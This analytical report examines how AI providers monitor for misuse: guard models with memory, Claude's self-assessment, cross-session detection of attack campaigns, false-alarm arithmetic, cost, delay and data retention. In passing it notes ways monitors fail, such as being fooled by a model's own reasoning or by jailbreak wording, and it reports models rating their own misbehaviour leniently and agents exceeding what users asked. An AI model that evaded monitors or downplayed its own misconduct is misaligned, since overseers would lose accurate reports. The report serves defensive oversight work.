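The buffer that Brown and colleagues tested showed that a record of past prompts helps a monitor recognise harmful users, though most of its flags were still wrong. The choice of past questions also matters. Liao and colleagues gave the guard model Qwen3-4B one earlier question alongside the new one. The model caught 53.8% of the harmful tasks when their retriever chose the earlier question, but only 41.8% when it was a random piece of the same task. The retriever seems to pick the pieces that reveal most about the goal. With five earlier questions, the retriever lost its advantage (72% against 73.4% for random pieces), presumably because five pieces cover most of a task however they are chosen.

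These figures show that memory helps a judge that can use it, but not that the judge has to be a separate system, since the same few questions could go into the deployed model's context window. Liao and colleagues cite MemoryBank and MemGPT, research systems that let a model retrieve text from outside its context window, as a sign that searching across sessions is practical.

### Is the second judgement any better?

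Almost any second check will catch some harmful requests that the model answered, because it flags more requests. Only a comparison at the same number of false alarms can show whether the check identifies harmful requests more accurately than the model's refusals do.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes this comparison for monitors that read a model's internal signals. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the model refuses 60 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. The monitor's threshold is then set so that it also flags exactly 5 harmless requests. The gain is the difference between the shares of harmful requests that the two catch:

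$$\Delta = -\hat{\pi}\,(1-h_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\hat{\pi})\,h_{\text{ans}}.$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, 0.6 in this example. The monitor flags a share $h_{\text{ref}}$ of the harmful requests the model refused and a share $h_{\text{ans}}$ of those it answered. The first term is what the monitor loses by missing requests the model refused, and the second is what it gains from requests the model answered.

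Say the monitor flags 90% of the refused requests and 20% of the answered ones. Then

$$\Delta = -0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.02,$$

so it catches 62 harmful requests where the model caught 60. If a model's internal signals were a more reliable guide than its behaviour, the gain should be clearly positive. The paper's title gives the result: the monitors worked no better than the model's own behaviour.

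This is a serious objection to replacing refusals with such a monitor, but providers usually add a monitor and keep the refusals. In the example, the 6 harmful requests that the monitor missed but the model refused do no harm. Together, the two catch 68 harmful requests instead of 60, but they also raise up to 10 false alarms instead of 5. The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained to refuse slightly more often, so that it also refuses 10 harmless requests. If that model would refuse 68 harmful requests, the monitor's judgement adds no benefit over stricter refusals.

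The second term therefore determines how much monitoring adds. A monitor that picks up the same warning signs as the model will mostly flag what the model already refused. To flag much of what the model failed to refuse, a monitor needs different information or different weaknesses. The monitors in this comparison read the model's own internal signals, so the result provides little evidence about a monitor that reads a user's earlier sessions.

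Even a separate monitor can inherit the model's mistakes if it reads the model's explanations. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes the incident in which a Claude model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it read this reasoning, and about 50% when it read only the tool calls and their results.

### When the model assesses itself

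In October 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that uses the same model it monitors. After each reply, the software appends a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude then writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm that would be, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. The assessment includes one sentence explaining what led to it.

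Users don't see the self-assessment. Business Today reports that it runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model since Fable 5. It doesn't block anything, so Anthropic still relies on its real-time classifiers for blocking. In this report's terms, self-assessment is asynchronous monitoring but not external monitoring, because the deployed model does the judging.

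Using the same model as the monitor saves a lot of computing. A separate monitor has to read the whole conversation from the start, but Claude has just read it, and the intermediate calculations are still in the KV cache. The only extra work is a short instruction and a few tokens of output. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali newspaper report, puts this at ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computing. The figure presumably describes the usual case, in which Claude finds nothing wrong, since ten tokens are too few for an explanatory sentence.

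The paper compares this with roughly 24% extra compute for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. That figure is for the first generation of classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues have since built a system that needs a small fraction of that. Self-assessment takes little compute, but probably no less than Anthropic's best inline monitor.

#### What the 78% measures

Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers compared self-assessment with a stronger prompted classifier, a language model that follows written instructions for spotting misuse. The 78% is the share of that classifier's flags that self-assessment also raised. The share of all misuse that Claude misses is unknown, because nobody knows how much misuse the traffic contains.

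Suppose there are 1,500 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 1,000 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000, or 78%. Its true recall could be anywhere from 52%, if it catches none of the other 500, to about 85%, if it catches all of them. The 78% figure isn't enough to determine where in that range the true recall falls.

If the comparison also relies on the stronger classifier to label conversations as harmless, it will count as a false alarm any harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches. This matters because Anthropic's main claim for self-assessment is that it has found misuse that nothing else found.

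The 94% is more encouraging, since reviewers most need to see the high-priority cases. But it has the same limitation, because it would leave out any serious case that the stronger classifier missed.

#### Why a model might flag what it didn't refuse

A model might answer a request and then report it, partly because a mistaken flag does not harm the user unless someone acts on it. The model can therefore flag a request on much weaker grounds than it needs to refuse one. Claude also makes this assessment after replying, when it can take the finished answer into account.

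This suggests that the same model becomes more useful for detecting misuse when it can flag cases it is uncertain about, so part of what a monitor adds does not depend on better judgment.

Self-assessment also seems to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of misuse. Prothom Alo reports that the researchers left some examples of fraud and cyber attacks out of the training data, and that Claude still recognised 90% of those threats. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms would be less likely to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve with each new model, since a better model will understand more of what it reads.

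#### The same weights twice

Whatever misled Claude during a conversation may still mislead it when it assesses that conversation afterwards. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model. Self-assessment works against such a prompt only if reviewing the exchange frees Claude from the attacker's framing.

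O'Shei slightly overstates how isolated an exchange classifier is, because the classifier reads the same misleading text and can be fooled by it too. But an attacker who has found wording that works on one model still has to find wording that works on the other, whereas when a model assesses itself, its context already contains the wording that fooled it.

There is also some evidence that models judge their own conduct leniently. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models' severity ratings of their own misbehaviour with those of an outside judge. The models rated nearly all of it minor and none of it highly severe. In a group of 478 cases, only one self-rating matched the judge's.

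Those models were reporting on themselves, while in self-assessment Claude mostly judges the user. The 94% for high-priority conversations would be hard to achieve if Claude played everything down. However, in the cases that matter most, when a jailbreak has succeeded, the conversation contains both the user's misuse and Claude's own mistake. A provider could check for leniency by comparing how often self-assessment agrees with the stronger classifier when Claude refused and when it complied. If agreement is much lower when Claude complied, the 78% overstates how reliable self-assessment is in those cases, because it includes many attempts that refusals had already stopped.

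Anthropic acknowledges that the method can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around its safeguards, according to Business Today. O'Shei expects providers to run self-assessment alongside fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override, which seems the best way to use it.

### Changing the rules

A provider normally has to retrain a model to change what it refuses, and then check that nothing else has changed. If a monitor follows written instructions, the provider can change it in an afternoon. When Pramod and colleagues reworded a monitor's instructions to focus on the assistant's latest action, the same monitoring model's performance on prompt injections rose from near chance to nearly perfect.

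Anthropic used this flexibility after it discovered criminals using Claude Code, its programming agent. It banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity and added a new detection method (Anthropic, 2025). Its safeguards for Claude Fable also prohibit some cyber security activities that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection, because they are so harmful in real attacks. Anthropic says it may add or remove items over time. If security teams complain that the monitor keeps blocking their work, the company can take an item off the list without changing the model.

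Besides updating a monitor, a provider can make quick changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives with every conversation. Anthropic lists this among its responses when monitoring flags a problem, along with changes to training. But a system prompt shares space with everything else the model must attend to, and users sometimes get models to reveal or ignore it.

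A monitor can apply a new rule to any old conversations the provider has kept and find the people who already received a dangerous answer. Retraining the model or changing its system prompt cannot do this.

### What a wider view has revealed

A refusal concerns one conversation, while monitoring can compare conversations across users. Anthropic has done this since at least 2024, when it introduced a tool called Clio. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explains that Clio extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic and the number of exchanges, and then groups similar conversations. Anthropic meant Clio partly for studying how people use Claude, but a cluster of unusual conversations can also reveal a new group of attackers.

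The best-known case came a year later, in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. Zhang and colleagues write that the model carried out most of the operation on its own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that criminals, politically motivated hackers and lone individuals worked in the same way. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

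In one operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations, the attackers divided the tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. A check on single exchanges handles this badly, because an agent that logs in to a server with a valid password looks like an administrator's script. The password was stolen in another session, perhaps with another agent, and only a monitor that can see both sessions has grounds to flag the login.

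In another case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to register web domains, configure servers, send deceptive emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Registering a domain and configuring a server are ordinary requests, but a monitor that reads a single conversation should flag other parts of the operation, such as rebuilding malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Monitoring across conversations is therefore not always necessary to detect such a group, though it helps to establish how far the operation extends.

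Comparing users can also show that people who seem unconnected belong to the same group. Anthropic found several clusters of criminals who stole data and demanded money not to publish it. The clusters had their own tools and seemed unrelated, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were affiliates of one collective, ShinyHunters.

Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity onto ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every observation fitted a category. The most dangerous users stood out because their AI agents linked techniques together and changed course without human help, which the catalogue has no entries for. A monitor that looks for individual techniques would therefore give a dangerous attacker and a clumsy one similar scores.

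Prothom Alo reports that in August 2026 self-assessment identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that involved a single customer, and that Anthropic passed them to the authorities. Even if Claude had refused every one of those requests, Anthropic would not have known about the customer without a system to collect the flags.

#### The cases nobody publishes

Anthropic caught all of these cases. In its September report, the company says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. The cases show that large operations exist and that investigators can reconstruct them from records, but not what share of operations the monitors catch, because the company has no list of those it missed.

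The report also states that Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. These safeguards may well explain why Anthropic found so little misuse, but the people who get past the strongest safeguards may also be the hardest to find. The finding is consistent with both explanations.

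The cases also don't prove that monitoring across sessions was what first detected the activity. The account of the Russian group describes its attacks in detail but not how they were first noticed, which could have been through a single blatant request, a tip from another company or a pattern across many accounts. The misses that become public may be found by accident, as when Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its own models while gathering transcripts for METR. A provider could better estimate its monitors' detection rate by having testers run realistic operations on the live service and counting how many the monitors find.

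### Acting on an account

After a refusal, a user can try again without penalty. A provider that keeps a record of earlier attempts can treat the next one differently. Anthropic says it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. This is a useful option between doing nothing and closing an account. It doesn't affect other users, and someone flagged by mistake returns to normal filtering without having to appeal.

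Applying more sensitive filters to an account only works if the account belongs to the person misusing it. In the ShinyHunters cases, the criminals stole AI keys from companies they had broken into, then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. More sensitive filters on that key would have affected its rightful owner as well. Cancelling the key would have been better, because it would have cut off the thief and the owner could have got a new one.

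Three weeks is a long time in these operations. In one breach, attackers went from first access to stealing data in bulk in only hours. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Closing an account after several weeks protects later victims, which is worthwhile when a campaign has many, but it doesn't protect the first. The power to act on accounts adds to what refusals can do, but most of its value depends on how quickly the provider uses it.

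### Could a better model do the same?

A sceptic might accept all of this and still argue that the money would be better spent on the model. Most of the gains come from information or instructions that a provider could give the model directly. The provider could retrieve a user's relevant past questions and put them in the context window, or change the system prompt when a new danger appears. If Claude can recognise misuse a moment after answering, further training might teach it to do so before answering, when it does more good. Anthropic already wants its models to handle longer conversations better. Ryan quotes its warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

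Training a model to refuse well also has a practical advantage, because the training stays with the model wherever it is used, while a monitor is separate software that someone has to connect. The Next Web reports that contractors used Claude for eleven months without its biological weapons classifiers, and that outside vendors had vetted them. By Anthropic's own account, many of those vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable class of attacker it worries about, so any protection for that traffic had to come from the model itself.

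The sceptic has a good case when it comes to memory within one account. A capable model that can read the forger's earlier questions should be able to connect them about as well as a monitor of similar ability. But the model can act on that connection only through its reply. If it refuses to discuss printing because of an earlier question about holograms, it also turns away the fan, and the forger learns that the provider has linked his questions. A monitor can record a higher level of suspicion without changing the answer, and the decision can wait until there is more evidence.

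The case is weaker when several accounts are involved. A provider could hardly put one customer's conversations into the context window of a model that is talking to another customer, since the model might repeat them. Comparing requests from different customers therefore requires a system that doesn't talk to any of them. That system could run on the same model, as self-assessment does, but it would be functioning as a monitor.

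Providers can use monitoring and refusals together. When its monitoring flags a problem, Anthropic can work with the teams that train Claude on changes to the reward models, the programs that score Claude's answers during training. Monitoring gives a provider one of its best sources of examples for improving refusals, and effective refusals greatly reduce the harmful traffic its monitors have to sort through.

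Neither approach settles whether an ambiguous request is honest. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a case from the September report in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The application was for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The project would have altered the virus to spread more easily and escape the immune system, then passed it through live animals and kept the variants that caused the most disease. Anthropic accepted that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous.

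Anthropic became more suspicious partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military research institute. That detail was in the application itself, so Claude could have noticed it as easily as any monitor. It isn't conclusive, because military institutes do study vaccines. Blocking was reasonable given how bad the worst outcome would be, but a second or third reader of the same document would have had the same doubt. To resolve it, Anthropic would have needed facts from outside the conversation, such as who the applicants were and who supervised their laboratory.

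## False alarms, delay and computing cost

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless conversations. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful; the true number is unknown because providers don't know how much misuse they miss. A monitor with 94% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, close to what Anthropic reports for self-assessment on high-priority conversations, would flag 94 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

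With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate $f$ than on recall $r$. In the example, raising recall from 94% to 100% would raise precision only from 0.094% to 0.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision almost tenfold. The table gives the precision of a monitor with 94% recall.

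| Harmful share of conversations | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |

Security researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

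Some tests of AI monitors account for prevalence, but under the assumption that misconduct is common. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, reports that a language model used as a judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, so 60% of the judge's flags were correct. If only one run in 100,000 were rogue, the same judge would raise about 5,900 flags for each correct one.

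*PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of cases are harmful and counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of them and achieves at least 70% precision. A monitor that misses 25% could have a false-positive rate of up to 2.8% and still meet the precision requirement. If only one case in 100,000 were harmful, it could raise at most one false alarm per 311,000 harmless cases. A prevalence of 8% may be reasonable for agents under pressure to misbehave, but it seems much too high for ordinary chatbot users.

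### Adding another stage

A provider can send every flagged conversation to a second monitor. If this monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it flags about 88 of the 94 harmful conversations and 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 8%, but the provider misses six more harmful conversations.

In practice, the stages aren't independent, because the harmless conversations that reach the second monitor already looked suspicious to the first. Both monitors may wrongly flag a pharmacist's question about overdoses for the same reason. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 20% of these conversations instead of 1%, about 20,000 false alarms would remain and precision would stay below 0.5%.

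Cunningham and colleagues' cascade gives a rough idea of how much two classifiers' false alarms overlap. The first classifier, which uses less compute, passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. They had set the stronger one to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats when it worked alone. If the two classifiers flagged chats independently, the cascade would have blocked about 0.01% of traffic, but it blocked 0.036%. Overlap is the natural explanation, though some of the difference may be real misuse or may arise because production traffic differs from the public chats. The researchers also compared the classifiers' scores directly, but only on jailbreak attempts, so that comparison doesn't show how often the classifiers raise the same false alarms.

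Their final system blocked 0.05% of exchanges. If 100 in every 10 million exchanges were harmful, at least 4,900 of the 5,000 it blocked would be harmless. A provider may accept this when a flag withholds one answer about chemical weapons, but could not if each flag led to a ban.

### People whose work resembles misuse

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some professions. When Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmless chemistry exam questions, the classifiers flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of expert-level questions. A chemist who asked five questions as hard as those in GPQA would have about a 78% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, so part of the problem is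 that small classifiers handle advanced chemistry poorly.

Providers sometimes accept false alarms deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false positives among legitimate biology users when it released Claude Fable 5. The system blocked these users' requests and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic decided that this was better than risking a catastrophe, and blocking the requests allowed it to offer the model to everyone else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

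Larger classifiers may help less in cyber security, where harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, as Kramár and colleagues point out. The only difference may be whether the user has permission.

#### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, the data software company Snowflake published a review that shows how much of this legitimate work a monitor can flag. Its detector looks for cyber misuse across a whole session with an AI agent, including the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results. Reviewers examined 610 sessions it had flagged in the company's internal data. They confirmed 21 detections, classed 2 as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561, or 92%, were authorised engineering and security work.

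Precision was therefore 3.4% counting only the confirmed cases, and would be at most 8% if all the unresolved ones turned out to be real. Most flagged activity was work such as defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and code optimisation. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. The confirmed cases included deliberate misuse and agents that went beyond what the user asked for. Other controls had blocked some of these attempts.

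A vendor reported these results from internal traffic, where security work is probably more common than in public traffic. The reviewers used a conservative standard, and Snowflake says the findings don't represent accuracy in production. The reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, so the detector's recall and false-positive rate can't be calculated from their review.

The company mentions 98.2% accuracy and a median delay of less than a second under its future plans, but describes no test behind these figures. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a monitor when misuse is rare. In the example of 10 million conversations, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

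### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to make a mistake. If each check has a false-positive rate $f$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If false alarms are independent across turns, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per turn has about a 4.9% chance of raising at least one over 50 turns. To keep the chance for the whole conversation at 0.1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.002% per turn.

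Checks within one conversation usually aren't independent, because the monitor rereads much of the same text each time. If it makes the same mistakes at every turn, the false alarm rate per conversation stays at 0.1%, and even in the worst case it can't exceed 5%. Errors are also uneven across users. Someone planning a garden may never set off the alarm, while someone writing a crime novel sets it off repeatedly. Published rates are therefore hard to compare unless they count the same thing. Pramod and colleagues count a harmless transcript as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point, which is a much stricter measure than a rate per message.

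Mistakes accumulate in user-level records over months. Suppose each user sends ten messages a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of an ordinary user's messages and 1% of a pharmacist's, with each error independent of the others. The operator could act on a single flag or wait until a user has three.

| User | One month: at least one flag | One month: at least three | One year: at least one flag | One year: at least three |
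|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 26% | 0.4% | 97% | 71% |
| Pharmacist | 95% | 58% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a monitor acts only after three flags, it catches few ordinary users over a month, but over a year it would catch most of them. An operator who keeps records for longer therefore has to raise the threshold or let old flags expire. No single threshold works for every user, because one high enough to spare a pharmacist whose legitimate questions draw many flags would miss an attacker who sends only a few suspicious messages.

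*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond to signals from an intrusion detector on a computer network. So few users are hackers that a user flagged by one signal may still be more likely to be an ordinary person than a hacker. Acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting lets the operator collect more evidence, though an attacker may finish in the meantime.

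A monitor can also compare users with their own past behaviour. AI Era's *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* summarises a talk about a Salesforce system that keeps a separate baseline for each user, AI agent and customer organisation. The pharmacist, who asks about overdoses every day, wouldn't stand out from her own baseline, but neither would someone who misused the service from the start. Axelsson also warns that attackers can teach such a system to treat their activity as normal. The 30 alerts in the title, one per 60,000 prompts, are easy to review, but the count doesn't show how many attacks the system missed.

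### The cost of reading a conversation again

The number of tokens a monitor reads largely determines its cost. A conversation with 50 turns of 400 tokens each contains 20,000 tokens. If the monitor reads the whole transcript again at every turn, it processes 400 tokens at the first turn, 800 at the second and 20,000 at the last:

$$400 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 400 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 510{,}000.$$

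If each turn is 400 tokens long, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes 510,000 tokens over 50 turns, 25.5 times as many as if it read each turn once. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so 100 turns would require about 2 million tokens.

Caching avoids much of this without removing any text. The monitor stores the intermediate calculations for everything it has read, so it only has to process the new turn fully. If reading a cached token cost a tenth as much as reading a new one, the 510,000 tokens would cost as much as 69,000 uncached ones. The operator has to keep the cache in memory between turns, which is wasteful if the user takes a long break. If earlier text changes, for example when the software replaces old turns with a summary, the cache becomes invalid from the point of the change onward.

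Other methods save more computation by processing less text. The figures in this table are for the same conversation without caching, except for the last two rows, which are averages over many such conversations.

| Method | Tokens read | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at every turn | 510,000 | Nothing |
| Whole transcript at every fifth turn | 110,000 | A flag can come up to four turns late |
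| Latest five turns only | 96,000 | Anything the user learned earlier |
| A 500-token summary plus the new turn | 44,500 | Details that the summary omits |
| Whole transcript for the 5% of conversations that a cheap first stage passes on | 25,500, plus the first stage's own cost | Every attack that the first stage misses |
| Whole transcript for a random 10% of conversations | 51,000 | Nine in ten conversations |

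The summary costs more than the table shows, because the monitor also has to write it. Updating a 500-token summary at every turn would mean writing about 25,000 tokens, and generating a token usually costs more than reading one.

A first stage that uses little compute limits the recall of the whole system, which may matter little for a familiar type of attack but a great deal for a new one. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, concludes that nearly every design choice of this kind saves resources but causes a loss elsewhere.

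Random sampling is a useful addition to a first stage because it is as likely to select a new kind of attack as a known one. It rarely catches an isolated incident, but if an attacker's campaign includes 20 conversations that the monitor would recognise, a 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one.

Having a monitor reason at length before scoring is another large expense. Pramod and colleagues compared four sets of instructions with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, Gemma 4 wrote 49 to 80 times as much text in the cases they measured, and its AUC on decomposition rose by 0.013 to 0.036. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much, and its AUC fell slightly in all four cases. An operator would probably do better spending the money on reading more of the conversation.

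The total cost of monitoring varies widely. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service, whereas Anthropic's newest classifiers add about 1%. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever people outside the company use GPT-6 Astra with tools, and says this has a significant computing cost. These systems are designed to detect different things, so the cheapest one can't simply replace the others.

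### Delay

Even a monitor that uses little compute can make a service feel slow. If it checks an answer in batches while the model is writing, the operator can either show each batch immediately and risk letting some harmful text through, or hold it until the check is complete.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the monitor checks 25 at a time. If each check takes 0.1 seconds, the user sees the first words after 0.6 seconds. The model writes the next batch during the check, so a 500-token answer that takes 10 seconds to write finishes 0.1 seconds late. If each check takes 0.7 seconds, the monitor falls further behind with every batch, and the answer finishes after 14.5 seconds. A small monitor such as DeepContext, which needs 19 milliseconds per turn, would cause no noticeable delay.

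A monitor that needs the complete answer before deciding, as TurnGate does, changes the user's experience much more. The user would see a blank screen for the full 10 seconds, plus the time for the check. An operator could use such a monitor only on conversations that a faster one has already flagged as suspicious, but the delay would then fall mainly on the people who already get most of the false alarms.

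For AI agents, the number of tool calls affects delay more than the speed of the text does. Holding each of 200 calls for one second adds over three minutes to a task. The delay may be acceptable in an overnight job, and the operator can reduce it by holding only calls that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### What reviewers can handle

People are much slower than any of these systems. Suppose that the 10 million conversations arrive in one day, a review takes five minutes, and a reviewer can read for six hours a day. Each reviewer then handles 72 flags. The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on the false alarms that remain:

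| Monitoring system | Flags per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 100,000 | 1,390 |
| Two stages, with 20% of the false alarms surviving the second | 20,100 | 280 |
| Two independent stages | 1,090 | 15 |

Operators set the threshold according to how many reviewers they have. Fifteen reviewers could handle a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Pramod and colleagues allowed 10% in their benchmark, and most of their monitors had a usable threshold at that limit. At a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type tested with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. The monitors gave the top score to too many harmless transcripts, and no threshold can separate transcripts with the same score. Good results at 10% are therefore weak evidence that a monitor could send its flags straight to human reviewers, though it might still work as a first stage.

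Reviewers also spend time on flags for requests that the model has already refused. A provider could put these flags in a separate queue and check it mainly for users who keep trying.

Reviewers may also stop taking flags seriously. Axelsson cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but he expected security staff to learn to ignore such alarms even when they had time to investigate them all. People whose whole job is to review flags may be more patient, but at Snowflake's rate they would read about 29 sessions for each confirmed case.

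Better information can make each review quicker. After its review, Snowflake decided to show reviewers, before anyone escalates a case, who owns the system, what the user had authorised and requested, and what the agent did. A reviewer who can see that a security engineer was testing her own company's server may need only seconds to dismiss the flag.

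## Who keeps the conversation records

Linking a user's sessions and reviewing a flag both require stored conversations, but many businesses use language models under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want it because their prompts often contain other people's confidential information. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for ways to monitor these customers across sessions, and they now offer to leave the records with the customer.

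### What a monitor can do without records

A provider can monitor conversations inline without retaining them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's automated systems already check each interaction under its zero data retention agreements. They can probably follow a whole session too, because the customer's software resends the earlier turns with each request.

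The monitor loses its user-level state. If the ticket forger works at a company with such an agreement and asks his four questions in four sessions, the provider discards each question before he asks the next.

Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for API customers with these agreements to enforce its usage policy. The forger's record would show four requests classified as harmless. Anthropic may also store text when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, according to *Zero data retention*, a documentation page for Claude Code. This helps when a request looks suspicious on arrival, but not when only a later request makes it look suspicious.

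OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, regardless of the customer's agreement, because US law requires it to report such material. It may also store encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, to speed up later requests. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and those approved become responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

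### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring conversations with its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5, to be kept for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered these models, but the text stayed with Amazon for customers using Amazon Bedrock and with Google for those using Google Cloud. Customers could still have zero data retention for other models.

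Anthropic argued that larger patterns of misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, appear only when its classifiers can compare many requests. By default, no employee can read the conversation records. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

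These limits didn't solve the customers' main problem, which was that Anthropic would hold the text at all. Anthropic reports that a company that adds another trusted data vendor has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Some industries also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and those rules would exclude even a careful reviewer at Anthropic.

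Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt them. She says this was because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR covers personal data, not company secrets as such, and lets vendors store personal data under certain conditions. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare agreement process even patient data under some settings that retain it. The obstacle for many firms was probably their own contracts and access rules, which a different design can satisfy.

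In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but still called the rule essential.

### Moving the records to the customer

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned cyber attack.

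Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

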